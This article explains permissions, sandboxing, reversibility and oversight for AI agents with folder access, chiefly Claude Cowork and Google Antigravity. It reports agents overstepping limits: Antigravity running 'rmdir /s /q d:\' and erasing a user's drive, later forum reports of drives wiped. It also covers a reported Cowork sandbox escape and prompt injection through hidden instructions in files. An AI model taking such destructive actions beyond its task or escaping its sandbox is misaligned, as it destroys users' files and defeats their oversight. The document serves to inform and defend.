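# AI agents with access to a folder: permissions, isolation, undo and oversight for people who do not program

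## How an agent with folder access differs from a chat assistant

An AI agent with folder access is an AI model that can read, change, create and delete files in a folder on its user's computer. It carries out a task through a series of these actions instead of only replying. AI companies began selling these agents to office workers and home users in January 2026. The user picks a folder (from then on a "connected folder") and types what they want, and the agent starts working. The best-documented of these products is Claude Cowork, from the US company Anthropic. It uses the same family of models, Claude, as Anthropic's chat assistant.

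A chat assistant takes a question, sometimes with a file attached, and returns an answer, which does nothing until somebody acts on it. An agent may use the same model, but it also runs commands, and a wrong command has often run by the time anyone reads about it.

### One request, done both ways

Suppose somebody has 600 files in their Downloads folder, about 40 of them receipts, and types, "Sort my Downloads folder and make an expense sheet from the receipts." This is a fairly typical request. In its launch post for *Cowork*, Anthropic suggested both sorting and renaming a user's downloads and turning a pile of screenshots into an expense spreadsheet.

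A chat assistant cannot see the folder, so the user finds the 40 receipts, uploads copies, and asks for a table. The assistant returns text or a new spreadsheet to download. For the sorting, it can only suggest a scheme (a folder for invoices, one for photos, file names that begin with the date), and the user then has to create the folders and drag 600 files into them. This is tedious, and many people would give up halfway. However, the original files change only if the user changes them, so if the assistant misreads a total, the receipt is still in its original place.

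With an agent, the user connects the Downloads folder and types the same sentence. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the help page for new users, sets out the general sequence: Claude analyses the request, makes a plan, splits the work into subtasks if it needs to, runs code and commands in an isolated environment, and delivers the result. For this request, that would come to something like:

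1. The agent lists the folder, with the name, size and date of every file.
2. It drafts a plan: which new folders to create, which naming pattern to use, which files look like receipts.
3. It opens the receipts and extracts the date, the shop and the amount from each.
4. It writes a script (a short program) that creates the folders and renames and moves the files, and runs it.
5. It builds the spreadsheet and saves it in the folder.
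6. It reports what it did.

Step 4 might take a few seconds, and it touches all 600 originals.

In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes connecting a folder of blog drafts on the day of the launch and asking which unpublished ones were closest to ready. The agent first ran a one-line command that listed every text file changed in the previous 90 days. It found 46 drafts, ran 44 web searches to see which he had already published, and recommended three. Willison thought this was a good response, although one of the three had already appeared elsewhere and he had never intended it for his blog. The mistake did no harm because he had only asked for advice. If he had asked the agent to move finished drafts into an archive, a similar mistake would have put files in the wrong place.

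### Permissions, isolation, reversibility and oversight

The two ways of handling the Downloads folder differ on four points.

| | Chat assistant | Agent with a connected folder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions: what can it touch? | Copies that the user uploads | Every file in the folder, including files the user has forgotten |
| Isolation: where does its code run? | Often there is no code; otherwise on the company's servers, with copies | In a restricted environment that can reach the connected folder |
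| Reversibility: what can the user undo? | Nearly everything, since the originals stay as they were | It depends on the action and on whether a backup exists |
| Oversight: who checks each step? | The user, who carries out each change by hand | The user, through progress displays, requests for approval and a final report, or a second automated check |

Permissions are the easiest of these to underestimate. Uploading a receipt to a chat assistant shares one file, while connecting a Downloads folder to an agent can share 600, often including bank statements, passport scans and letters from the doctor. Syracuse University's security overview, *Claude Cowork*, warns that users may not fully understand how much access they are granting. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* says that financial records, passwords and personal data should not be in a folder that the agent can reach.

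Anthropic similarly advises users in its safety guidance to keep financial documents away from Cowork. This conflicts slightly with the expense-sheet example, since receipts are financial documents too. The guidance is probably best read as advising users to put the receipts in a separate folder and connect only that one.

Isolation is meant to contain mistakes in the programs that the agent writes and runs, which nobody has reviewed. A sandbox is any environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach. The host is the user's own computer and operating system, as opposed to an isolated environment running on it or elsewhere. A container is a sandbox that keeps programs apart while they share an operating system's kernel (its core, which manages memory and hardware) or a substitute for it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating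 system, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host.

None of this protects the connected folder, because the agent has to reach that folder to do its job. Anthropic says that isolation protects the computer but "doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access you've granted". Even the strongest virtual machine would not stop the script in step 4 from filing the tax returns under "Installers".

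Isolation also doesn't stop prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it acts for someone other than its user. One of the 40 receipts might be a PDF from a stranger that contains a line of instructions to the agent. The model receives both the user's request and the file's contents as text, and it can mistake the contents for a request from the user. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Cowork feature brings Claude Code's agent capabilities to people* describes this as a fundamental flaw of large language models that nobody has solved. Chat assistants have the same flaw, but a chat assistant that follows the hidden instructions may only have access to one receipt and be able to write a reply, whereas the agent has access to the whole folder and possibly the internet.

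A user can simply ignore a chat assistant's bad answer, while the difficulty of undoing an agent's work depends on what it did. Anthropic requires the user's explicit permission before Cowork permanently deletes a file. Renaming, moving and overwriting don't count as deletion, but they can also do damage. If an agent renames 600 files badly, all of them still exist, but their owner may not know which is which. Overwriting is worse because the file remains but its earlier contents are lost.

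The last difference is oversight. In the chat version, the user moves every file by hand and so checks every move without thinking of it as checking. The agent's user has to supervise deliberately, and may not understand what the agent is doing. Willison could read the first command in his session, which used a standard program called find to list files. Adding one word to the end of that command would make it delete every file it lists. Someone who has never used a command line would have trouble telling the two versions apart.

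Anthropic also asks users to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. Willison objected at launch that this is unfair to ask of people who don't program. He seems right, because spotting a suspicious command requires knowing what an ordinary one looks like. An approval prompt (a request that the user allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it) helps only if the user understands it. According to an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check is replacing most such prompts by default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

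The four points trade off against each other, which is useful in practice. Someone who copies the 40 receipts into a new folder and connects only that folder regains much of the safety of a chat assistant, because the agent works on a small number of copies and any damage is easy to repair. Copying doesn't protect against disclosure, though, because a duplicate receipt contains the same information as the original.

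### From a programmers' tool to Cowork

Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Programmers ran Claude Code from a terminal, a window where you type commands instead of clicking. Anthropic says developers used it for coding, as expected, but quickly started using it for almost everything else too. The company built Cowork to offer the same thing to people who don't use a terminal.

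Anthropic released Claude Cowork only for the Mac on 12 January 2026, as a "research preview", an early release for gathering feedback. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported that access required a Max subscription, at $100 or $200 a month. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company extended it to the cheaper Pro plan four days after the launch, made it generally available on Mac and Windows on 9 April, and offered versions for the web and for phones from 7 July.

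Willison described Cowork as regular Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox that the user doesn't have to configure or even know about. The sandbox is an improvement, and he admitted that his own habits with Claude Code were less careful. But the audience changed much more than the tool did. Programmers can usually understand a command before they allow it, and most keep their work under version control, which stores earlier versions of every file. An office worker with a Downloads folder typically has neither advantage.

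Anthropic's launch post warned that Claude can take "potentially destructive actions (such as deleting local files)" if instructed to, and that users should give very clear guidance about these actions because Claude might misinterpret an instruction. Claude can therefore delete a file that nobody really asked it to delete. "Sort my Downloads folder" is fairly safe wording, but "Clean up my Downloads folder" is not, because many people would use "clean up" to mean deleting files and many others wouldn't. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Claude Cowork* led with the warning and repeated Anthropic's advice to consider limiting the tool to one folder and to keep separate backups.

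### What users gain

Despite the warnings, people want agents with folder access because they take over dull work, such as sorting 600 files, which takes an afternoon by hand. The user doesn't have to upload files, copy tables out of a chat window or rename files one at a time. Anthropic lists sorting hundreds of files into categories, renaming them to a consistent pattern and producing spreadsheets with working formulas among the typical uses. Work that runs on Anthropic's servers continues after the user closes the laptop, but the desktop app has to stay open if the task needs files on the computer.

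There is little evidence on how much time this saves, and most of it comes from the seller. In Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), Paul Simpson, the finance chief of LifeMoves, says that after less than ten minutes of prompting, Claude worked through stacks of county, state and federal budgets and wrote a report that would have taken his team weeks. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and Simpson does not say how anyone checked the report. Still, a large time saving on a task like that is believable.

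His task, like many of the best uses, also didn't require changing any originals, because the agent only read documents and wrote a new one. The expense sheet in the Downloads request is similar. The agent has to read 40 receipts and create one file, and if the file is wrong, the user can delete it and try again. Only the sorting requires changing the originals. A user who wants most of the benefit with much less risk could hand over the expense sheet and think harder about the sorting.

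Agents also use more tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage, than chat assistants do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, cites a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study in which agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat tasks did. The study covered coding, so the ratio for a folder of receipts could be very different, but Anthropic itself tells users that multi-step tasks use up their allowance faster.

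### The merger of chat and Cowork

Until September 2026, Claude users chose between the two kinds of assistant by clicking "Chat" or "Cowork". On 16 September, Anthropic began to merge them, starting with its Pro and Max plans, and by late November the change was still reaching users in stages. In the merged version, every conversation starts as a chat. If the task needs code or files, the same conversation moves into an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. The user is not asked to switch, according to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, which is written for owners of Team plans. For those plans, Anthropic scheduled the merged version to turn on by default on 1 December 2026, unless an owner keeps it off, and the separate modes to end on 1 February 2027. OpenAI plans a similar merger of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, according to Nolan.

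People found it frustrating to decide in advance where a task belonged, which is a reasonable motive for the change. But in *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, the technology blogger Vonk (2026) argues that the model now makes that decision and, because it also does the work, cannot independently judge whether it chose well. He adds that selecting a mode used to give users a moment to think about the size of the request, and that users who have the new version cannot go back.

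Vonk's objection is strongest for work on Anthropic's servers, where a quick question can turn into a long job without the user deliberately choosing it. It is weaker for files on the user's own computer, because Anthropic keeps that access optional and requires the user to link the computer through the desktop app. Without that link, Claude may write a script and build a spreadsheet from uploaded receipts, but it cannot reach the 600 originals in Downloads. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork expands to all paid plans on macOS and Windows* had described direct access to the local hard drive as the key difference between Cowork and web chat. In the merged product, that difference now begins when the user decides to connect a folder.

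## Google Antigravity and the deleted drive

Connecting an agent to one folder protects the rest of a computer only if something prevents the agent from acting outside that folder. In November 2025, less than seven weeks before Anthropic released Cowork, a coding agent working on a small hobby project erased a whole drive.

The agent was Google Antigravity, a program for writing software with AI. Google had launched it on 18 November and advertised it to both professional developers and hobbyists. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user only as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece. He told the site that he isn't a developer and knows only a bit of HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of web pages. He wanted a program to help photographers pick a few good shots out of many. It would let him rate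 each picture and then sort the files into folders by rating.

Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that, to fix a problem in the unfinished program, Tassos had to restart its server, the part that runs in the background and sends pages to the browser. He first asked Antigravity to clear the cache, a folder of temporary files that the software can rebuild, which had to be done before the restart. The agent ran a command, and he soon found that his D: drive was empty. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), an entry in a public collection of reported AI failures, dates this to 27 November, nine days after the launch.

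The command was `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025). `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` removes everything inside it too, and `/q` stops Windows from asking for confirmation. All of this is normal for clearing a cache. The mistake was the target, `d:\`, which is the root (the top level) of the drive and should have been a folder inside the project.

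The command also bypassed the Recycle Bin, and a recovery program could not restore most of the media files. Tassos had already backed up most of the deleted files to another drive, so the harm was much smaller than the headlines suggest.

He asked the agent whether he had given it permission to delete everything on D:. "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that," it replied, adding that it was "deeply, deeply sorry". The apology is the most quoted part of the story but probably the least informative, because a model can produce a fluent apology or explanation whether or not it has correctly identified what went wrong. How-To Geek attributes the wrong target to an error in processing the path (the file address), but this relies on the agent's own review of its logs. The command is better evidence, because it would empty the drive whatever the reason for the wrong target.

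### What rests on the user's word

Tassos is the source for nearly everything in this account, including what he asked for, which settings he used, what the drive held and how much he recovered. The information comes from his Reddit posts, his answers to The Register, and an 11-minute video that shows Antigravity's console and the agent's replies. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and was investigating, without confirming or disputing the details. The AI Incident Database's entry, opened in March 2026, still describes the deletion as something he "reported" and lists no later finding from Google.

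His account is still believable. The command does what he says it did, he admitted his own part in the accident, and he didn't give his full name.

His own part was mainly using a setting called Turbo. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings*, in an unofficial copy of an early version, lists three options for terminal commands. With "Off", the agent needs approval for every command except those the user has allowed in advance. With "Auto", the agent decides whether to ask. With "Turbo", it runs every command without asking, except those the user has forbidden. The Register reports as fact that Tassos was using Turbo, and he blames it in the title of his video. How-To Geek treats it only as a possibility, citing a commenter who couldn't reproduce the deletion in any other mode. Since Tassos named the setting himself, he probably had it on.

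Other Reddit users blamed him for this. Tassos accepted some of the blame but argued that Google shared it, because the user chose to trust the tool and the company built one that could issue a catastrophic command with nothing to stop it. He also said the setup process never suggested a safeguard such as a container, and Antigravity never asked him for access to the whole drive.

This division seems fair. Someone who turns on Turbo agrees that the agent won't ask before it acts. It is much less clear that a hobbyist also agrees to let every command reach every file he owns, because the setting's name and description are about approval and don't mention which files a command can reach.

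The recommended settings might not have protected him either. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that they let the system decide when a command needed human approval. If the model had mistaken the command for one that cleared a cache, it could easily have classified it as safe because of the same mistake. Putting `rmdir` on the forbidden list would have blocked the command, but also the correct version of it.

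### Why one wrong path could reach the whole drive

A program normally runs with the rights of the account of the person who started it. Any program it starts normally gets the same rights, and so does any command an agent runs. When a command tries to delete a file, Windows checks whether the account may delete it, but not whether a person or an agent chose the command, or whether the file has anything to do with the task.

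An ordinary account can usually delete almost everything on a second drive like D:, where people often keep photographs and documents. A reply in *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D* (2026), a thread on the coding agent Cursor's support forum, warns that terminal commands on Windows run with the user's full permissions, so a clean-up can affect more than the user expects.

This makes small errors in a path dangerous. Suppose the project was in `D:\photo-app` and its cache in `D:\photo-app\.vite`. The path names the drive first, then the project, then the cache. If the end is missing, the rest is still a valid path, but to something bigger. `D:\photo-app` is the whole project, and `D:\` is the whole drive. There is no reason for Windows to report an error, because the account is allowed to delete any of the three.

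According to Google's settings page, the agent by default has access only to the workspace (the project folder) and a folder of Antigravity's own data. The agent nevertheless deleted everything else on the D: drive, which this restriction appears to rule out.

The most likely explanation is that the rule covered the agent's built-in tools for viewing and editing files but not the commands it ran in the terminal. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that coding agents in general enforce such rules themselves, and that some of the rules don't apply to arbitrary commands. Alternatively, Tassos might have changed the setting or opened the whole drive as his project, but neither fits well with his statement that Antigravity never asked for the whole drive.

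### The same command with a folder limit

If the operating system or a container had let the agent's commands change files only in `D:\photo-app`, the result would have depended on how that limit worked.

If the agent had been running in a container that shared only the project folder, it could not have reached the rest of the D: drive. A command to delete `D:\` would probably have failed with an error, and the agent would have had to try again. If the command had targeted the top of the shared folder, it would have deleted the project but none of the user's other files.

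A limit can also work directly on the host, where the operating system leaves the whole drive visible to commands but blocks changes outside the project folder. `rmdir` would then have failed on Tassos's other folders on D: and emptied only the project folder. He would have lost his unfinished program, but at most nine days of work with Antigravity, which had been out for only that long.

The limit might not have protected his photographs, because he would have needed some in the project folder to test a program that sorts them. Losing copies wouldn't have mattered, but any originals in that folder would have been as exposed as before.

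The 600 originals in the Downloads folder would be just as exposed, since the agent has to change them to sort them. In an unverified complaint titled *Critical Bug Report*, a user says Antigravity deleted an active file within a project. A folder limit would not have prevented that. A limit on changes may also let the agent read files elsewhere, so it doesn't necessarily protect private information.

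Still, a folder limit would have made this accident minor without requiring Tassos to understand the command. The main drawback is inconvenience. Cursor says that many terminal commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic steps in building and testing software, and that a naive sandbox would block them and break the agent's work.

### What Google changed afterwards

Google later added this kind of limit to Antigravity, although it isn't clear whether Tassos's case had anything to do with it. In *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, DeepakNess describes a feature that runs the agent's commands with limited access to files and the network. At first, users had to turn it on themselves and it worked only on Macs, so it would not have helped Tassos, who was using Windows.

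In the forum thread *Error executing cascade step*, several Windows users report that from version 1.21.6 the agent could no longer run commands, because Antigravity tried to set up a sandbox that it didn't support on Windows. A bug report about version 2.0.4, *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*, describes a sandboxed terminal on Windows 11, so Antigravity apparently had some form of sandboxing on Windows by then, though it was broken for that user.

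Version 2.0.3 offered a choice between "Full Access", "Sandboxed" and "Strict". Users complained in *Antigravity 2.0.3* that the setting kept jumping back to "Full Access". One of them checked and found that Antigravity had saved the choice correctly but displayed it wrongly. Users who don't know where to check the saved setting have to rely on the display.

According to a reply in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, the agent needs approval to touch files outside the user's trusted folders when "Sandboxed" is selected. If this rule had applied to Tassos's project, he would have seen an approval request before the command reached the rest of the D: drive. Users can still turn off most of these checks.

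Google's advice to beginners has also become more cautious. *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* tells new users to choose "Review-driven development", in which the agent frequently asks for review. In the main Antigravity application, a project consists of one or more chosen folders and has its own security settings, according to a Google tutorial for "users and developers of all levels". One setting makes the agent wait for the user to review every terminal command and file access.

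The default settings are less consistent. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, a tutorial for the terminal version, shows a settings screen where access outside the workspace is off and requests for review are on, but the sandbox is off. With those settings, the main protection against a command like the one that erased the D: drive is a person who reads it and sees that the target is wrong. Tassos, who knows some JavaScript, might have noticed a bare `d:\`, but many office workers would not.

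### Later reports of deleted drives

Users have since posted a handful of complaints about similar losses on the companies' own forums. These complaints are unverified, and they can't show how often agents delete drives, because people who lose a drive are much more likely to post than people whose agent cleared a cache correctly.

The closest parallel is *CRITICAL BUG* (2026). In it, an Antigravity user says he lost the contents of his C: drive on 21 July 2026. He had used the agent for months to download scientific journals. After a small download error, he told it to delete the working folders from that session and start again. He posted what appears to be the agent's explanation. It again attributes the loss to `rmdir`, this time run on a single backslash, which Windows reads as the root of the current drive.

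He first wrote that the agent acted without asking for confirmation, but later that it frequently asked and that he had got used to approving its requests. He also first described losing decades of files, but later said he had recovered most of his work from the cloud. Other users blamed him for giving an agent full access, much as Reddit users had blamed Tassos eight months earlier. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, another user says that Antigravity erased his C: drive twice.

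In the Cursor complaint from June 2026, a user had moved his Windows desktop to a 2-terabyte D: drive and asked the agent to clean it up. He says the agent deleted more than 30 years of personal files and left only a few folders of development work. Recovery software found files of the right size, but they contained only zeros. The reply in the thread advised him to turn off automatic running, review destructive commands and keep the agent out of folders with personal files.

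If his account is accurate, the agent worked in the folder he had named, and restricting it to the desktop would not have prevented any of the deletions. He would have needed a backup, or a sandbox that let the agent move and edit files but not delete them.

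## How Claude Cowork isolates its work from the computer

Antigravity probably applied its folder rule to the agent's file tools but not to the commands the agent ran, so a command with one wrong path could empty a drive. Cowork was stricter when it launched on 12 January 2026. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine (VM) on the user's Mac, and the only personal files in the VM were those in the folder the user had picked. Anthropic has since changed this arrangement twice, and new tasks on the individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) no longer run on the user's computer.

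The parts of an agent can run in different places. The model, Claude, runs on a server in every version of Cowork. The control loop is the program that sends the user's request to the model, carries out the step the model returns, sends back the result, and repeats until the task is finished. The file tools are ready-made functions for listing, reading and writing files. The code consists of the commands and scripts that the model writes for the task.

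Code is the hardest part to control. A file tool does only what its programmers built it to do, so an app can check each request against the list of connected folders before carrying it out. But a script can do anything its environment allows, and checking it beforehand means working out everything it might do. All three designs therefore run code in an isolated environment, although where the control loop and file tools run has changed.

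| Design | Control loop | File tools | Code | What enforces the folder limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full VM (from January 2026) | In a VM on the computer | In the same VM | In the same VM | The VM, which contains only the mounted folders |
| Host loop (standard by June 2026) | On the host | On the host | In a VM on the computer | The app's permission checks for file tools, the VM for code |
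| Cloud (the only option for new Pro, Max and Ultra tasks from 6 October 2026) | On Anthropic's servers | In the desktop app, for files on the computer | On Anthropic's servers | The desktop app's permission checks |

### Everything inside a virtual machine

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the original design "full-VM mode". It used the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. Anthropic opened Cowork to Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January and brought it to Windows on 10 February. For the Downloads folder with its 600 files, a session would have gone roughly like this:

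1. The user connects Downloads, and the desktop app starts the virtual machine.
2. The app mounts Downloads, so that the folder appears inside the virtual machine as if it belonged there.
3. The control loop, which is already inside, gets a script from the model that renames and moves the files.
4. The script runs in the virtual machine and changes the real files through the mount.

A mount gives Claude access to the original folder, not a copy. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, written for people who assess the government edition of Claude, confirms that changes go directly to the folder on the disk. If the script moves a receipt, it moves the original file in the user's Downloads folder.

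The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of running programs, and it has no access to the computer's other files. Scripts open files through that kernel, which can reach only a simulated disk and the mounted folders. Underneath, the hypervisor controls which parts of the real computer's memory and hardware the virtual machine can use. A script that looked for the user's Documents folder would get an error, because that folder doesn't exist inside the virtual machine. A rule telling the agent to stay out of Documents would be much weaker, since the agent could misunderstand or ignore it.

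Anthropic also planned for the possibility that code gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms it lists operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work against an agent with full control inside the machine.

In the full-VM design, keeping the control loop inside the VM also meant that no process could exempt a command from the restrictions. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox controls whether the restrictions apply to each command. A hidden instruction in a document, or a tired user clicking "allow", can lead that process to run a command without them.

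Login credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, in the host's keychain (the operating system's encrypted store for passwords). The virtual machine received only a token, a pass with narrower rights that was valid for one session. Code running there therefore couldn't leak the credentials, whether through a careless user, a mistaken model or an attacker. However, this did not protect a spreadsheet of passwords that the user kept in Downloads, because mounting that folder gave the virtual machine access to every file in it.

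### Mount modes and symbolic links

Cowork offers three mount modes. In read-only mode, the agent can open files but not change them. This would be enough for the 40 receipts, as long as the agent could save the expense sheet somewhere else. In read-and-write mode, it can also create, change and delete files.

The third mode lets Claude read and write files but not delete them, which suits a job like sorting Downloads. A limit like this might have helped the Cursor user who asked for a tidier desktop, although it doesn't protect against overwriting.

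Anthropic does not explain whether the user or the app picks the mode. Cowork asks before permanently deleting files, so it may start without the ability to delete and add it once the user agrees, but this is a guess. In the government edition, one way to get read-only access is to attach files one at a time instead of connecting a folder. Anthropic says the app then makes those files available to the virtual machine as read-only. Someone with 40 receipts could attach them in a few minutes.

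A folder limit also has to deal with symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that stand for a file or folder somewhere else. A symbolic link resembles a shortcut, but the operating system follows it automatically, so a program that opens the link gets the target and may not detect the link. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for Claude Code users, gives the example of the Mac's `/tmp` folder, which is a link to `/private/tmp`.

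Suppose Downloads contains a link called `old-taxes` that leads to `Documents/Taxes`, and the agent requests `Downloads/old-taxes/2024.pdf`. If the app checks only the path as written, it allows the request because the path begins with an approved folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens a file in Documents, a folder the user never connected.

The app avoids this by resolving the link first. It replaces `Downloads/old-taxes/2024.pdf` with the file's real location, `Documents/Taxes/2024.pdf`, and compares that with the approved folders. The real location is outside Downloads, so the app refuses access.

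The order matters most for file tools that run on the host, where the real Documents folder exists. Inside a virtual machine, the same link would normally point to a folder that doesn't exist there.

### The control loop moves to the host

The full-VM design was strict, but it made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Claude couldn't help the user find out what was wrong, because the control loop was inside the virtual machine too. The cause can be an ordinary Windows problem. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* includes instructions for users whose virtual machine service has stopped, or whose computer saves new content to the D: drive instead of C:. Many office workers would struggle to fix either problem on their own.

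Anthropic therefore moved the control loop onto the user's computer but kept code execution in the virtual machine. By June 2026, the *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* described this as the normal design, although organisations that had joined during the research preview were still waiting to be switched to it. If the virtual machine fails, Claude can still answer, fetch web pages, and read and write files in connected folders. Only commands and scripts fail, with the message "workspace unavailable".

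Claude now works on the Downloads folder in two ways. When it reads a receipt with a file tool, the desktop app checks that the file is in a connected folder and opens it directly on your computer. When Claude writes a script, the app passes it to the virtual machine, where Downloads is also available. File tools and scripts can't always reach the same files. In the government edition on Windows, for example, file tools can work on a network drive that commands in the virtual machine can't reach.

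Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses code can reach. That seems right for code. For file tools, though, a permission check in Anthropic's own app replaced a boundary that had been enforced by the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic warns in the same post that custom components are often the weakest. It reports that the established hypervisors and containers held up, while its own additions failed, including a network filter that let files leave by a permitted route.

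A mistake in the app's check could in principle expose any file that the user's account can open. The change still looks reasonable, because file tools have few functions and so are much easier to check than scripts, and because people tend to abandon or work around a safeguard that keeps the product from starting.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These are add-on programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, such as a database. Inside the virtual machine, they were harder to audit, tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and in some cases couldn't reach the software they were meant to connect to. They now run directly on the computer with the same permissions as any other program, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. The folder limit doesn't confine them, so installing one takes about as much trust in its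 maker as installing any other software.

### Cloud sessions

When Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and phones on 7 July 2026, it also began running tasks in the cloud by default, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* noted that users could still choose local sessions.

Later that month, security researchers at Accomplish AI reported that Cowork could get out of its local virtual machine on a Mac and reach files that the user had not connected. Accounts of Anthropic's response conflict. The OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) says Anthropic addressed the issue, but *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports only a partial mitigation, and 9to5Mac's *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac,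 gain full access to all files* describes some users as still vulnerable. The partial mitigation is more believable because the OECD text is an AI-generated summary. It also fits the new default of cloud sessions, which avoid the local virtual machine without repairing it.

On 6 October, Anthropic stopped letting individual users choose where new tasks run. According to its help article *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks on Pro, Max and Ultra plans run in the cloud, and users can't switch back. Tasks already under way on a computer stay there until they finish, with a banner saying so. The same article says older scheduled tasks move to the cloud automatically, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists some of them among the tasks that still run locally.

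Based on these two articles, the expense sheet would now go something like this:

1. Anthropic's servers create a sandbox for this one session, and the control loop and all code run there.
2. When Claude needs a receipt, the request travels through Anthropic's service to the desktop app on the user's computer.
3. The app checks that the receipt is in a connected folder and that the user's permissions allow the action.
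4. Claude fetches a copy of that file, and code in the sandbox can work on it.
5. Claude delivers the spreadsheet to the session, or writes it to the connected folder through the app.
6. When the session ends, Anthropic's servers destroy the sandbox.

A script in the cloud works on copies of files, so a command like the one that erased Tassos's drive would damage only a temporary sandbox on a server. But Claude can still change the originals by sending requests to the desktop app, including by giving them bad names. The app's permission check is the only thing that keeps a cloud session from opening the Documents folder, because there is no local virtual machine to act as a second barrier.

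The connection works only while the desktop app is open, so closing the app cuts off access to the computer even if the session continues. Sessions that the user starts on the web or a phone can't reach local folders unless they are scheduled tasks. The sandbox can't connect to the user's home or company network, and its outgoing traffic passes through a filter that code in the sandbox can't change. Its tokens expire within hours. Credentials for connected services, such as an email account, never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers contact those services separately.

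The main drawback of a cloud session is reduced privacy. Anthropic's servers process any local file the session opens, and Anthropic saves the session to the user's account. The copies can outlast the sandbox because their deletion depends on when the user deletes the session.

Even local sessions were never completely private, because the model runs on a server and whatever Claude read from a file had to be sent there. Local and cloud sessions differ most for files that code can process without the model reading them. A script in a local session's virtual machine could shrink 500 photographs, for example, without any of them leaving the computer, whereas a cloud session has to copy all 500 to Anthropic's servers first. The copying also makes cloud sessions slower, and Anthropic warns of delays with very large files or large numbers of them.

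### Where local sessions remain

Companies have more choice than individuals over where sessions run. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, sessions on these plans can run in the cloud or on the user's computer. Cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans, but an owner can turn them off. For Enterprise plans they are off by default, and an owner has to turn them on and then give groups of employees access. Local sessions use the host-loop design, which runs file tools directly on the user's computer and code in the virtual machine.

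Some organisations can't run Cowork sessions in the cloud. Sessions must stay local if an Enterprise customer applies Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, to Cowork. The government edition always runs commands and code in a virtual machine on the user's device. Local sessions also have drawbacks for employers, partly because ordinary security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

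Anthropic says that the merged version of chat and Cowork runs tasks in the cloud, with no option to run them locally. Unless Anthropic adds one before the separate modes end on 1 February 2027, Team users will probably lose local sessions too.

### Stronger isolation for people who can't judge commands

Anthropic isolated its other two products differently. Its chat assistant, claude.ai, runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container's file system lasts for one session, and the code has no access to files on the user's computer, so a bad script can do little damage. Anthropic says the security work for claude.ai was mostly about protecting its own systems and protecting customers from one another. The cloud version of Cowork is similar but adds a connection to the user's computer.

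Ordinary containers share a kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container. The claude.ai container therefore uses gVisor, a substitute kernel that handles most requests itself. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine, which has its own complete kernel, as the strongest separation among the options it compares. A virtual machine starts more slowly because it has to boot a whole operating system.

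Claude Code, the programmers' tool, has the lightest isolation of the three. It runs directly on the user's computer, and at first it relied mainly on asking before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that uses operating system features. Commands in the sandbox can read files outside the project folder but can change only files inside the folder, and they have no network access by default.

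Claude Code's sandbox covers commands and the programs they start. Its file tools follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers run outside the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, so someone in Tassos's position would need a container, a virtual machine or Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows.

Anthropic bases these differences on a sensible principle, "Match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight." Developers can usually judge an approval prompt, but many office workers can't, so a boundary that holds no matter what they click is worth a slower start for them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* gives the same explanation for Cowork's stronger boundary.

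The principle is convincing, but Anthropic goes a bit too far when it rates Cowork's reliance on the user as "N/A". Users don't need to read commands, but they still have to choose a suitable folder, decide whether to allow permanent deletions, and notice when the agent does something they didn't ask for.

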